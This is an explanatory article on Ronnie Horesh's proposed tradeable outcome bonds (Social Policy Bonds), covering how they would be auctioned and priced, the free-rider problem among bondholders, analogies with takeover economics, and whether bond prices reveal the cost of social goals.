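# Tradeable outcome bonds: can market prices on social goals steer public decisions?

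## What is a tradeable outcome bond?

A tradeable outcome bond, or outcome bond, is a security that pays no interest and that its issuer redeems for a fixed sum only once a stated social goal, such as halving the crime rate, has been met. Until then, anyone can buy or sell it at the market price. The economist Ronnie Horesh proposed these securities in 1988 as Social Policy Bonds and has argued for them ever since. No one is known to have issued one.

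In *What are Social Policy Bonds?*, Horesh specifies that the issuer auctions the bonds on the open market and that holders can trade them at any time. The terms fix a goal and a sum of money, but leave open who will do the work and how. In the *Introduction* to his book on the subject, Horesh envisages governments as issuers, but also the United Nations, the World Bank, non-governmental organisations, rich philanthropists and groups of concerned individuals.

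### One bond from auction to redemption

Horesh (2000), in *Injecting incentives into the solution of social problems*, describes a city authority that is willing to spend at most £10 million to halve its crime rate. The authority first specifies that crime must fall below 50 per cent of its current level and stay there for a sustained period, say a year. It must also choose a settlement measure, the statistic or test that decides whether the bonds pay. The number of crimes reported to the police is a poor measure, because where crime is very high people may stop reporting minor assaults and burglaries. Horesh prefers surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims.

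The authority then auctions one million bonds and promises to pay a fixed £10 for each, the redemption value, once the goal is certified. Investors will probably think crime is unlikely to halve, so they may bid as little as £1. At that price the authority raises £1 million, so its net cost would be £9 million if crime halves. If crime never halves, it owes nothing and keeps the £1 million. An investor who buys a bond for £1 could see its value rise by 900 per cent.

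After the auction, investors trade the bonds with one another on the secondary market. The authority gets no money from these trades, and its promise of £10 a bond stays the same whoever holds them.

Many buyers would be passive holders, who do nothing about crime and hope the price will rise. Others would be active holders, who act to make the goal more likely to be met. Horesh suggests fairly ordinary measures: neighbourhood watch schemes, encouraging parents to keep a closer eye on their children, subsidies for hiring unemployed people, and cheap window locks and burglar alarms. An active holder could run these projects or finance people who do, borrowing against the bonds if necessary.

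In an invented example, a security firm buys 300,000 bonds at £1 each and spends £200,000 fitting locks and alarms in the streets with the most burglaries. Burglary drops, other investors decide that the target is closer than they had thought, and the price rises to £2. The firm has spent £500,000 and owns bonds worth £600,000, so it can sell them for a profit of £100,000, although crime in the city is still far above the target. The owners of the other 700,000 bonds have also doubled their money, without paying for any of the work. This free riding might leave nobody willing to pay for it.

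If the surveys show crime below the target level for a full year, the certifier named in the terms confirms the result, and the authority pays £10 per bond to whoever holds it that day. Earlier holders have already made their gains or losses by selling. Horesh proposes that the authority issue a second set of bonds shortly before this point, to keep crime at its new level or reduce it further. He expects the second issue to achieve more per pound because people will have found cheaper methods during the first.

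### How investors would arrive at a price

The £1 bid in Horesh's example relies on two ordinary ideas in finance, expected value and discounting. Expected value is the size of a payment multiplied by the probability of receiving it, so a one-in-ten chance of £10 has an expected value of £1. Discounting reduces the value of a later payment because money held today can earn interest. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, £10 due in ten years is worth £6.14 today.

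For a bond that will pay out on a single known date or not at all, the two ideas combine into one formula:

price = p × R ÷ (1 + r)^T

Here p is the probability that the goal comes about, R the redemption value, r the yearly interest rate and T the number of years until payment. With R at £10, r at 5 per cent and T at ten years, a price of £1 corresponds to a probability of about 16 per cent. That price would also fit a goal that everyone regards as certain but 47 years away. Horesh's bond has no final date, so an investor would have to work out the discounted payment for each of many possible dates, weight it by the probability of that date and add up the results. Investors who dislike risk would bid less than this total, because they can lose everything they paid.

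An active holder can therefore raise the price by making success more likely or by achieving it sooner. Doubling the probability doubles the price, while bringing a ten-year goal forward by five years, at the same probability, raises it by only about 28 per cent.

The auction also affects how much the authority pays. Suppose one bidder is confident of halving crime quickly for £4 million and a rival is confident of doing it for £3 million. Leaving interest aside, the first could pay up to £6 a bond for the whole issue without making a loss, and the second up to £7. The rival wins with a bid just above £6, so the authority's net cost is about £4 million, compared with £9 million if the bonds had sold for £1. Taxpayers therefore get much of the saving when competing bidders know how to reach the goal. When nobody knows how, bids will stay low, and if the goal is met the authority will pay nearly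 the full £10 million, with the extra money rewarding bondholders for taking on the uncertainty.

### Paying for outcomes

Horesh objects that existing policy rewards people for activities rather than results. A police force or an environmental health department may have excellent intentions, but its income does not depend on its success in cutting crime or pollution. In health care, he argues, funding depends on the lobbying strength of medical specialists, so preventive medicine, which has no powerful lobby, gets very little. If the government instead paid for a broad result such as longer life expectancy, bondholders would have a reason to look for the cheapest way of achieving it. His blog page *Processism* (2026) gives the example of subsidised advanced driving courses for young car and motorcycle owners. Officials dividing a health budget among specialities would probably not consider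 such courses, but the holder of a "Health Bond" could compare their effect on the nation's health with that of any other spending.

This argument about incentives is plausible, but the 2000 article doesn't estimate how much more a bond issue would achieve per pound than a police budget does. The argument is also stronger for some goals than for others. Horesh grants in *Why no Social Policy Bonds?* that a government that wants a cleaner lake and can easily identify the main polluters doesn't need bond traders, because it can regulate or tax the polluters. He thinks the bonds suit broad, distant goals that require a changing mix of methods and that nobody really knows how to reach. His favourite recent example is nuclear peace sustained for at least 30 years, which would be easy to verify and which he thinks existing policies do nothing to make more likely.

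Horesh also acknowledges that bonds with such goals are hard to test in small, short trials in one district. Trials would be cheap mostly where simpler policies would do, so it is hard to produce the evidence that might persuade a cautious government.

### Why holders must be able to sell

In *Why the bonds must be tradeable*, Horesh argues that if investors couldn't trade the bonds, they would have to hold them until redemption to make any profit. He reckons most investors want their money back within about ten years, so they would back only goals that looked achievable in that time. That would rule out ending war or sharply cutting a national crime rate. The issuer might try a modest target instead, such as a 2 per cent cut in crime, but a change that small could easily happen by chance.

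With a secondary market, a holder can do five years' useful work towards a thirty-year goal, then sell at a price that reflects the progress so far. Later holders can do the same, so nobody has to wait thirty years to make money, much as shareholders can profit from a company that has never paid a dividend. But each seller needs a buyer who believes that the progress is real and that later buyers will believe it too. Investors will also still discount distant payments. At 5 per cent a year, £10 due in thirty years is worth only £2.31 today even if payment is certain, so a bond for a distant goal needs a generous redemption value to make early work profitable.

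Horesh's other main reason for making the bonds tradeable is that they can change hands as the work changes. Large social goals take many steps, no one can list those steps in advance, and the people best at the first may be very bad at the fourth. Suppose the bonds trade at £4, and a specialist in the next stage could raise their value to £7 by spending £1 per bond. The specialist can pay up to £6 per bond without losing money, so a sale at £5 benefits both sides and moves the bonds to someone who can do more with them. In an article for Alliance magazine, Horesh makes the stronger claim that the highest bidders will be those best placed to advance the goal.

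A high bidder may simply be an optimist with no plan for achieving the goal. The bonds also do not have to change hands. Horesh points out that a large investor could hold them from issue to redemption and subcontract each stage, and that a single buyer who did so would in effect have a performance contract with the government. If the bonds are traded, an outside organisation that would now do better can buy them itself, whereas under a fixed contract someone in government or the contracting firm has to recognise that it would do better and be willing to hire it. Trading would also produce a continuously updated price, which Horesh expects to be useful to policymakers as a sign of progress.

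### How it differs from its neighbours

The word "bond" is slightly misleading. An ordinary government bond is a loan from investors, which the government spends and then repays with interest on a fixed date. The Scottish Government, for example, has planned its first bonds for 2026 to 2027 to fund infrastructure and public services. International bodies also borrow this way. A $4 billion World Bank bond described in SDG Knowledge Hub's *World Bank Issues Sustainable Development Bonds Worth Billions* pays interest twice a year and matures in August 2033. The proceeds support projects against extreme poverty, but the repayment date does not depend on whether poverty ends. In Horesh's crime example, the money raised at auction is almost incidental. The authority is chiefly selling a promise, and the buyers then find the money for the work.

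A social impact bond is more similar to a tradeable outcome bond, but it is a contract that is not normally traded. *A Theory of Social Impact Bonds* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which an investor funds a service provider and the government pays a return that depends on how the outcome compares with a benchmark set beforehand. GlobalCapital's *Outcome-based financing is here to stay* reports that Region Stockholm issued a bond of 30 million kronor (€2.9 million) to fund a healthy-living programme for 925 people at risk of type 2 diabetes. The investor, Skandia, makes money if the programme works and loses money if it fails. The programme, its participants and the investor are all settled at the start. An outcome bond on the same subject might target the diabetes rate of the whole region and leave the choice of programme and participants to whoever holds the bonds.

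A prediction market contract has a similar payment rule to an outcome bond. It might pay £1 if a given event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders can read a price of 30p as roughly a 30 per cent chance. But the winnings come from traders who took the other side, and the market exists to forecast the event. An outcome bond's issuer puts in outside money so that some holders will try to change the odds.

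| Instrument | Who pays | Who works towards the goal | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome bond | The issuer, only if the goal comes about | Active holders and anyone they hire | Holders, who can lose the purchase price and whatever they spent on the work |
| Ordinary government bond | The government, with interest, whatever its spending achieves | Public bodies and their contractors | Taxpayers; holders lose only if the government defaults or if they sell at a bad price |
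| Social impact bond | Usually a government, if agreed results follow | A chosen service provider | Investors, in whole or in part |
| Prediction market contract | Traders on the losing side | Nobody, as far as the contract is concerned | Traders on both sides, who may lose their stakes |

### From Blenheim to 2026

Horesh first presented the idea in July 1988 to agricultural economists meeting in Blenheim, New Zealand. The library record of the *Papers presented at the New Zealand Branch, Australian Agricultural Economics Society Conference* (1988) lists "Social policy bonds" under his name. An environmental version followed in the CEED Bulletin's *Investing for the future* (1991), and delegates to a working party of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had copies of that article at a meeting in Paris in December 1994.

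Horesh recalled in *Epilogue*, in late 2008, that his proposal had met with both enthusiasm and neglect. At the end of 1996 the Yale economist Robert Shiller wrote to him praising it because it would create "a large interest group for the solution of important problems". Bondholders would have a financial reason to press for anything that brings the goal nearer, and most social goals have no such constituency. In April 2002 Horesh presented a long paper to a joint meeting of the OECD's agriculture and environment committees. Most national delegations commented, mostly to say that the idea was very interesting but unworkable, and one delegate remarked that adopting it would put them all out of a job. The paper went no further. By 2008 a few private individuals were planning to use their own money to fund bonds on voter registration, literacy in developing countries and open-source software,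 but none are known to have been issued.

Social impact bonds, a related contract that is not traded, have done better than tradeable outcome bonds. Social Finance (2017), a British organisation, says it launched the first one in 2010, for work with offenders in Peterborough. Horesh says that his proposal led to these contracts. Cohen (2026), who co-founded Social Finance, gives a different origin in *Impact is the answer for cash-strapped governments*: two colleagues came to his office in 2009 to ask about tying a financial return to lower reoffending. Cohen counts over 300 social impact bonds in 40 countries, but Johnson, in *A Failure to Scale*, judges that they have not lived up to their early headlines.

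As of early December 2026, no government, charity or private backer is known to have issued a tradeable outcome bond. In a March 2026 blog post, *Why Social Policy Bonds have gone nowhere*, Horesh attributes this partly to politicians' short horizons and their reluctance to give up control over spending. He no longer expects any government to try the bonds and has turned to philanthropic organisations instead, so far with little success.

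## Would bondholders pay for the work?

Even if a philanthropist issued outcome bonds, free riding might leave the work undone. Horesh notes in *Free riding* that much of the criticism of his proposal has centred on this problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where some people contribute and others benefit without contributing from cases where nobody contributes and nothing gets produced. A city can tolerate some bondholders profiting from burglar alarms that others bought, but it gains nothing from a bond issue if every holder waits for someone else to buy the alarms.

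### When acting pays

Suppose an investor holds a share s of an issue with a total redemption value of R. Without any work, the goal has a probability p0 of success, so the holding is worth s × R × p0 on average. If the investor spends C on work that raises the probability to p1, the holding is worth s × R × p1. The investor therefore gains from acting only if

s × R × (p1 − p0) > C

The price paid for the bonds doesn't appear, because that money has gone whether or not the work happens.

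Horesh's crime bonds consist of one million bonds of £10 each, so R is £10 million. If a £2 million programme raised the chance of halving crime from 10 per cent to 60 per cent, it would add £5 million to the value of the issue, and the bondholders as a group would gain £3 million by paying for it. But a single holder collects only their share of the £5 million, so they would need more than 40 per cent of the bonds to profit. Someone with 30 per cent would spend £2 million to gain £1.5 million.

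The example assumes that traders are risk-neutral (they care only about average payoffs), agree on the two probabilities, and don't discount later payments. With discounting, the £5 million would shrink and the holder would need a larger share.

Edmans and Holderness (2016) derive the same condition for companies in *Blockholders*, a survey of research on large shareholders. A shareholder who pays the full cost of an improvement receives only a fraction of the gain, so some worthwhile improvements never happen. Dividing a large stake among several investors makes this worse. One investor with 60 per cent of the crime bonds would pay for the programme, but two investors with 30 per cent each would not, unless they agreed to split the cost.

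Cheap work is much easier to justify. If a £50,000 scheme raised the chance of success by five percentage points, it would add £500,000 to the total value of the bonds, and anyone holding more than 10 per cent of them would gain by paying for it. Many small crime-reduction projects might therefore go ahead even if ownership were fairly scattered.

The condition also includes only what the holder pays. In the blog post *Free riders?* (2008), Horesh lists subsidies for buses, subsidies for catalytic converters and lobbying for a higher petrol tax among the ways to raise the value of a clean-air bond. Lobbying might cost a bondholder very little even if the tax cost drivers a lot, so it could appeal to investors whose stakes are too small to justify buying buses.

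### Getting hold of enough bonds

Somebody still has to buy 40 per cent of the bonds. Suppose a company buys half the crime bonds at £1 each, which is the fair price while the chance of success is 10 per cent. It pays £0.5 million for the bonds and £2 million for the programme. The programme raises the bonds' value to £6 each, or £3 million in total, so the company's expected profit is £0.5 million.

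If the sellers know about the programme, however, they will expect a bond to be worth £6 once the company has done the work, so they will ask for £6. Half the issue then costs £3 million and the programme another £2 million, but the company ends up with bonds worth only £3 million, so it loses the £2 million it spent on the work. If it expects this loss, it won't buy the bonds or run the programme. The bonds will then be worth only £1, and the sellers would have done better to accept £1.50.

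Both sides gain at some prices. A buyer of half the issue breaks even at £2 a bond. A buyer of the whole issue can spread the £2 million over twice as many bonds, so could bid up to £4.

That sole buyer is most likely to appear at the original auction, because the city is the only seller that isn't trying to free ride. It wants the work done and can offer the issue as a single lot. If rival companies with the same programme bid the price up to £4 a bond, the city takes in £4 million and expects to pay out £6 million, so its net cost is £2 million, the same as the cost of the programme. If the city sold the bonds in small lots instead, a passive bidder who was sure that someone else would run the programme would pay almost £6 for a bond, and so could outbid the company that has to run it.

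### Horesh's reply

Horesh expects the market to correct an excess of passive holders. If they own most of the bonds, little gets done, the goal looks remote and the price falls. Cheaper bonds offer a larger possible gain, which attracts people willing to work towards the goal. These buyers offer small holders a little more than the market price, build up a big enough stake and start work. Horesh accepts that some passive holders will keep their bonds and profit. But in *Arguing for and against Social Policy Bonds* (2023), he predicts that active investors will at some stage own most of the bonds.

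If nobody expects the crime programme, the price does fall to £1, which makes the programme profitable. It is harder to keep the price down while buying several hundred thousand bonds, because holders who notice heavy buying have good reason to suspect that someone is about to act and to ask for a higher price.

Horesh also argues that the bonds are worth most to people prepared to advance the goal. That is true if no one else is going to act. Once someone else is going to act, a bond is worth £6 to a passive holder, who pays none of the programme's cost, but only £2 to the company that buys half the issue, because the programme costs it £4 for each bond it owns. The passive holder then has no reason to sell at any price the company can afford.

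A large passive holder has more reason to sell than a small one. Someone with 70 per cent of the issue knows that if they refuse, no one else can gather the 40 per cent needed and the bonds will stay at £1. A buyer who took the whole 70 per cent could pay up to about £3.14 a bond without losing money, so any price between those two could suit both sides. This supports Horesh's hope that bonds will pass from one specialist to the next as the work changes, since a handover between two large owners could work well. Buying from thousands of small owners is much harder, because each thinks that their own refusal will make no difference.

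### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson (2001), an economist at George Mason University, made a more general objection in an email headed *Re: Social Policy Bonds*. If speculators know as much as an active holder about the chances of success, they will bid the price up to match those chances, and the holder can't profit from the work. To profit, a holder must be able to help achieve the goal and must know better than other traders how hard the holder will try, or how well the work will go. Hanson concluded that the bonds shouldn't be used for a goal that one wants to reach with high probability.

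This limit could be tight. In the crime example, if other traders think there is a probability q that somebody will run the programme, they will value each bond at £1 + £5q. A company buying half the issue breaks even at £2 a bond, so it can profit only if q is below 20 per cent.

| Share of the issue bought | Highest price the buyer can pay without an expected loss | Probability of the programme implied by that price |
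|---|---|---|
| 40% | £1.00 | 0% |
| 50% | £2.00 | 20% |
| 60% | £2.67 | 33% |
| 80% | £3.50 | 50% |
| 100% | £4.00 | 60% |

If traders' estimates are right on average, a programme that depends on someone buying half the issue in the market can go ahead at most one time in five. The overall chance of halving crime is then at most 20 per cent, although the programme could raise it to 60 per cent if it went ahead. If someone buys every bond, the overall chance is still at most 40 per cent.

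This reasoning applies to bonds bought from other traders, but not to a bidder who buys the whole issue directly from the city, since the city will accept £4 even when it knows the work will be done. Hanson's conclusion is therefore too strong for an issue sold to a single owner. But such an issue is very close to an ordinary performance contract, and loses much of what trading was supposed to add.

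The active holder doesn't necessarily need a secret method of cutting crime. Cornelli and Li (1999), in *Risk Arbitrage in Takeovers*, studied arbitrageurs who buy shares in companies facing a takeover bid and then sell some to the bidder. They found that each arbitrageur's knowledge of their own presence gives them enough of an advantage to make trade with other shareholders possible. Someone quietly buying up crime bonds would similarly know, unlike the sellers, that a large owner with a plan exists.

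### The same problem in company takeovers

Economists have studied this problem most closely in takeovers. A raider might hope to buy a badly run company from thousands of small shareholders, run it better and profit from the rise in its value. Grossman and Hart (1980) showed why this may fail in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*. Each shareholder is too small to affect whether the bid succeeds, so each refuses to sell for less than the improved value. The shareholders would then keep the gain from improvements that the raider pays for.

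Burkart and Lee (2018), in *Activism and Takeovers*, give the example of an investor who owns 10 per cent of a company and can raise its value from 0 to 100 at a cost of 8, but must first gain control by buying at least another 40 per cent. The other shareholders won't sell below the improved value, so she makes nothing on the shares she buys. Her only gain is 10 on her original stake, which leaves a profit of 2 after the cost of 8.

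Buying more can even leave her worse off. In Burkart and Lee's next example, she can raise the company's value to 100 at a cost of only 7, or to 200 at a cost of 20. Once she owns half the company, she will prefer the larger project. The sellers foresee this and raise their price accordingly, so her profit falls to zero. If she could win control by campaigning while keeping only her 10 per cent, she would choose the smaller project and make 3. An active bondholder who had to buy openly would have a similar reason to stop at a small stake and settle for modest work.

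A raider needs enough votes to replace a company's managers, but a bondholder can fit window locks without winning a vote. The bondholder will probably have to spend more, though. An activist shareholder pays for a campaign, and the company then pays for most of the changes. Burkart and Lee cite an estimate that campaigns between 2000 and 2007 cost $10.5 million on average, about a third of the activist's average gross return. A crime bond has no company behind it, so the active holder has to finance the entire programme.

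Grossman and Hart proposed writing terms into a company's charter that withhold some of the gain from shareholders who refuse to sell. An issuer could try something similar, perhaps by letting anyone who gathers 60 per cent of the bonds buy the rest at their average price over the previous year. The price would be hard to set. Burkart and Lee find that a right to force out the remaining shareholders doesn't help a bidder, because shareholders hold out for what they expect to receive in the forced sale. A lower compulsory price would help an active bondholder, but it would also let someone who had merely heard good news early force others to sell their bonds cheaply.

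Uncertainty weakens the problem a little. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* shows that Grossman and Hart's result need not hold when it is uncertain whether a bid will succeed. A shareholder who turns down a low offer then risks being left with shares in an unimproved company. In the crime example, a bondholder offered £1.50 should accept if they think the programme has less than a 10 per cent chance of going ahead. So, as Hanson also argues, low offers can succeed, but mostly when success looks unlikely.

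Company ownership is fairly concentrated. Edmans and Holderness report that 96 per cent of listed American companies in a 1995 sample had at least one shareholder with 5 per cent or more, and that such shareholders together owned about 39 per cent of the average company. This seems encouraging for Horesh. But they also find that the evidence is against the idea that scattered shares gather into large stakes when a company needs fixing and scatter again afterwards. Horesh's account, in which a falling price draws in active buyers, depends on a very similar process.

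### Buying quietly

A buyer keeps more of the gain by buying before anyone knows their plans. *Activism, Strategic Trading, and Liquidity* (Back, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues, 2016) models an investor who trades a company's shares and then decides how much effort to put into improving it. Her only private information is the size of her stake. She can still profit as long as other people are trading for unrelated reasons, such as a sudden need for cash. This "noise trading" hides her orders, and she tends to buy when the noise traders are selling. Edmans and Holderness cite evidence that activist hedge funds time their purchases to coincide with sales by institutions that need cash.

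The required stake is a serious obstacle for the crime bonds. American investors who plan to influence a company must announce themselves once they own 5 per cent of its shares. An investor with 5 per cent of the crime bonds would spend at most £250,000 on a programme that adds £5 million to the value of the issue. An issuer could choose looser disclosure rules, but buying 40 per cent of an issue would be hard to hide unless the bonds traded very heavily, and bonds on a distant social goal may trade little.

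Busy markets also make it easier for a large bondholder to sell instead of doing the work. Edmans and Holderness explain that when other traders think an improvement is unlikely, the low price encourages a large holder to buy more and do the work, whereas if they expect the improvement, the high price encourages the holder to sell and do nothing. Suppose traders are fairly confident about the crime programme and the price reaches £5. A company with half the issue could sell its bonds for £2.5 million, if it could do so without moving the price. If it ran the programme instead, it would have bonds worth £3 million but would spend £2 million, leaving only £1 million.

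Secret buying can therefore pay for some work on a public goal, most plausibly for small projects that need only a small stake. It costs the issuer money, because the active buyer's profit comes from people who sold too cheaply, and investors who expect this will bid less at the auction. Policymakers also get little warning of the work from the price.

### Spreading the risk

Admati, Pfleiderer and Zechner (1994), in *Large Shareholder Activism, Risk Sharing, and Financial Market Equilibrium*, found a reason for large investors to buy even when they can't hide their trades. In their model, investors dislike risk, and one of them can bear it better than the others. Dasgupta and Mathews (2022) simplify the argument in *Delegated Blocks*. The large investor pays a price that already includes the value of her future work. But the small investors want to carry less risk, so she can still gain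 by buying a few more of their shares. Because she can't commit to stop trading, she keeps buying until her share of the company matches her share of the market's capacity for risk.

If she can bear 30 per cent of the risk, she ends up owning 30 per cent of the company and does as much work as that stake justifies. This is more than scattered shareholders would do, but less than a sole owner would. A bondholder with 30 per cent of an issue would pay for a project only if every £1 spent added at least £3.33 to the value of the whole issue.

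Outcome bonds are risky because they may pay nothing, so a wealthy foundation or fund might well hold them more comfortably than a small saver. The argument works best when the effort can grow smoothly with the stake, as it might with a series of neighbourhood schemes. The proof that Dasgupta and Mathews restate requires each addition to the stake to be worth less to the investor than the one before. A single £2 million programme doesn't meet that condition if it is worth paying for only when the investor holds more than 40 per cent of the issue.

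Much of the money that could absorb this risk is also managed for clients. Dasgupta and Mathews show that a fund investing clients' money will hold a smaller stake and do much less work than an investor with the same capacity for risk who invests their own money. The managers' effort depends on their own share of the fund, which is often tiny. An insurer or a wealthy family investing its own money would therefore be a more promising active bondholder than a large mutual fund.

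### Agreements among large holders

Bondholders could also share the cost. Suppose five investors own 20 per cent of the crime bonds each. None would pay for the programme alone, because each would spend £2 million to gain £1 million. If all five split the cost equally, each pays £400,000 and comes out £600,000 ahead. But one could do better by dropping out, because the other four would still gain by paying for the programme. Another could then drop out for the same reason.

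Investors stop dropping out when three members are left. Each pays about £667,000 to gain £1 million, and each knows that if one leaves, the other two won't continue, because they would have to pay £1 million each and would only break even. The programme therefore goes ahead, and the two investors outside the agreement gain £1 million each without paying.

If a thousand investors each held 0.1 per cent, more than 400 would have to sign, and nobody could tell whether their own signature was needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's similar eighteenth-century observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

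In *Free riders?*, Horesh predicts intense competition for the bonds before the issue, then explicit or tacit collaboration among the large holders. *Leader-Follower Dynamics in Shareholder Activism* (Cetemen, Cisternas and colleagues, 2026) analyses how shareholders can collaborate without an agreement. One activist trades first, and a second learns from the market how much the first is likely to contribute before deciding how much to buy.

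Free riding gets worse when the two activists tend to start with similar stakes. The leader then buys less than she otherwise would, to give the follower more reason to buy and take on more of the cost. When a large stake for one tends to go with a small stake for the other, the leader buys more and carries more of the cost herself. In both cases, two activists create more value than one would alone.

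Shareholders in the United States have reason to coordinate in this roundabout way, because the rules let them talk to one another but heavily restrict formal groups. The issuer of an outcome bond could instead invite holders to sign binding contracts to share costs, and could sell the bonds in a few large lots to keep the number of holders small enough for them to negotiate. This looks like the easiest of the ways around free riding to apply to a public goal, since it doesn't require secrecy or many careless sellers. But the issuer would have to give up some of the wide ownership and open trading that Horesh wants.

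### Better than existing policy

Horesh thinks free riding matters only if it makes the bonds worse than the alternatives, including doing nothing. He points out that society already accepts a good deal of it. Landowners profit when a new transport link reaches them, and passive shareholders profit from the efforts of executives who own shares. The comparison with executives is rather weak, because they draw salaries and spend the company's money, while an active bondholder does neither. But Horesh is surely right that few people would mind if some passive investors profited from several decades of world peace.

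The crime bonds illustrate what this tolerance might cost. Suppose the city sells every bond for £1, and a company then quietly buys half of them at that price and runs the programme. The city has taken in £1 million and expects to pay out £6 million. Its net cost of £5 million covers £2 million for the programme, £0.5 million in profit for the company and £2.5 million in profit for passive holders. The city could have had the same work done for a net £2 million by selling every bond to a single buyer at £4 each, or by hiring an ordinary contractor if officials had known what to ask for. The extra £3 million could still be worth paying if officials would never have found the programme themselves.

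If all the bondholders stay passive, the city loses nothing on average, since it takes in £1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of paying out £10 million. But the bonds will have done nothing to reduce crime, and if the city cut its own programmes because it expected bondholders to take over, residents will be worse off than under the old policy. Bonds spread among many holders could easily fail Horesh's own test in this way if the goal depended on one expensive programme.

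## What does the bond's price reveal?

In *Social Policy Bonds and price signalling* (2017), Horesh argues that the bond market would show how much it should cost to reach a goal such as halving crime. He subtracts the money raised at auction from the bonds' total redemption value and takes the difference as the market's best estimate of that cost. A city with no other way to get this estimate might accept paying £5 million for £2 million of work, as in the last example.

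### Horesh's estimate of costs

Horesh gives the example of a local authority that issues one million bonds, each redeemable for $10 when crime falls from 50 units to 40. If the bonds sell for $5 each, the authority learns that this cut will cost at most about $5 million, including the bondholders' profits. It then issues another million bonds that pay $10 each when crime falls to 30 units. These sell for $4, so Horesh puts the cost of the second cut at $6 million and the total at $11 million. The authority now knows the marginal cost of cutting crime, or the cost of each further step, and can decide whether to aim for 20 units.

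Suppose bondholders then finance research that finds better ways to reform offenders, and the two bonds rise to $8 and $7. The authority's bill is still $11 million because it has already sold the bonds, though it will probably have to pay sooner. But Horesh infers from the new prices that the two cuts would now cost only $2 million and $3 million. He expects further cuts to be cheaper too, and thinks policymakers could tell roughly how much cheaper by following the market.

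Horesh also expects the bonds' backers to be able to rely on the price for much of their monitoring until the goal is close. If nobody could trade the bonds, the backers would have to check progress themselves. In his article for Alliance magazine, he says that the bonds will rise when the market comes to expect the goal sooner and fall when it comes to expect the goal later. *Social Policy Bonds*, an overview on his website, adds that the bonds would lose value if their holders were failing.

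If crime falls to 40 units, the authority will have paid out exactly $5 million more than it took in. Officials could work that out by subtracting the auction receipts from the payout, without any theory of markets. Horesh also wants the figure to measure what it costs to reduce crime, which it would do only if the bond's price depended on very little besides that cost.

### What goes into a price

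The pricing formula given earlier left out three things. A fuller version is

price = p × s × R ÷ (1 + r + k)^T − w

As before, p is the chance of reaching the goal, R the redemption value, r the yearly interest rate and T the number of years until payment. The new terms are s, the probability that the issuer pays what it owes; k, the extra yearly return investors want for taking a risk; and w, the cost per bond, in today's money, of any work the buyer still expects to pay for.

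Officials know R and can look up r. That leaves five unknowns and only one price, so investors with very different expectations can bid the same $5 for a $10 bond.

| What the buyer expects | Why the buyer bids only $5 | Cost of the work, per bond |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of prompt success, with no work needed | The bond will pay nothing half the time | $0 |
| Certain success in about 14 years, with no work needed and interest at 5 per cent | $5 would grow to $10 in an ordinary investment over the same time | $0 |
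| Certain and prompt success, once the buyer has spent $5 per bond | The buyer deducts the spending | $5 |
| An 80 per cent chance of success in five years, a 98 per cent chance that the issuer pays, interest of 4 per cent plus 2 points for risk, and some work | A little of everything | $0.86 |

Horesh's method gives a cost of $5 per bond in every row, but that figure is correct only for the buyer who has to spend $5. If success is certain in 14 years without any work, the authority has in effect borrowed $5 million at 5 per cent and bought no reduction in crime. Officials who mistook the interest for the cost of fighting crime might drop the target as too expensive, although crime was going to fall anyway.

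The later rise from $5 to $8 is just as hard to interpret. It could follow a research breakthrough, as Horesh supposes, but it could also follow from the holders' own spending. If the bonds were at $5 because holders had to spend $5 on each to cut crime, the price would reach $8 once they had spent $3 of it. The cut would still cost $5 million in total, and there would be no reason to expect the next ten units to be cheaper. A fall in interest rates could also produce much of the rise. If rates fell from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, a bond certain to pay in 14 years would go from $5 to about $7.55 without anyone learning anything about crime.

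### A sole bidder for the crime bonds

The £10 million issue of crime bonds shows how large the error can be. A £2 million programme raises the chance of success from 10 to 60 per cent, so a sole bidder could pay up to £4 million for the whole issue and still cover the programme's cost.

Horesh's subtraction gives £6 million as the cost of halving crime, but only £2 million of that is the cost of the work. The other £4 million reflects the 40 per cent chance that the programme fails and the city keeps its £10 million.

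Spending £2 million on the programme doesn't guarantee that crime will halve, but it raises the chance by 50 percentage points. If many similar cities ran the programme, each extra city that halved its crime would therefore cost £4 million, not £6 million.

If competition has pushed the bid as high as it can go, a price of £4 million does imply that no bidder knows how to halve crime with certainty for less than £6 million. If the company knew how to guarantee success for £5 million, it would do that instead, and could bid £5 million for the bonds. The £6 million figure could be useful to a city that insists on success, but it would badly mislead one that wanted to know how much the bondholders were about to spend, or whether its own police could run the same programme for less.

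### When passive buyers set the price

After the auction, the price depends on who is buying and selling, and many of them will be passive holders. A passive buyer doesn't expect to pay for any work, so w is zero for that buyer, no matter how much the work costs someone else.

Suppose a company owns half the crime bonds and everyone expects it to run the programme. The other bonds trade at £6, so Horesh's method puts the cost of halving crime at £4 million. Before anyone expected the programme, they traded at £1, which put the cost at £9 million. Including the £6 million estimate from the sole bidder, there are now three estimates for the same £2 million programme.

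The method can also give a figure that is much too low. Suppose a different goal has no chance of success unless someone runs a £5 million programme, which would raise the chance to 90 per cent. A company with 60 per cent of a £10 million issue gains £5.4 million from the programme, so it goes ahead. Once traders are sure that it will, they pay £9 a bond, and the subtraction gives a cost of £1 million for the goal.

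Costs do affect passive buyers indirectly, because expensive work is less likely to happen. The price can therefore stay the same over a wide range of costs and then fall sharply. The company with half the crime bonds gains £2.5 million from its programme before costs. Traders who know this will pay £6 a bond whether the programme costs £500,000 or £2.4 million. If the cost rises to £2.6 million, the company cancels the programme and the price falls to £1. Officials watching the price would not see that costs were rising until the work stopped.

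### What climate-linked bonds suggest about risk

So far, we have assumed that traders of the crime bonds are risk-neutral. Real investors usually also care about when a payment arrives, and will pay more for an asset that does well when the rest of their finances do badly. Economists have studied this effect in proposals for climate-linked bonds.

Broeders, Dimitrov and Verhoeven, in *Climate-linked bonds*, propose government bonds that pay more as average temperatures or greenhouse gas levels rise, much as inflation-linked bonds pay more when consumer prices rise. In their model, people who would lose money in a warmer world buy the bonds as insurance, and people who wouldn't supply them in return for a profit on average. The price therefore consists of the expected payment, discounted for interest, plus a risk premium. The premium grows with the share of people exposed to warming, their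 dislike of risk, the damage caused by each extra degree, and the uncertainty about future temperatures.

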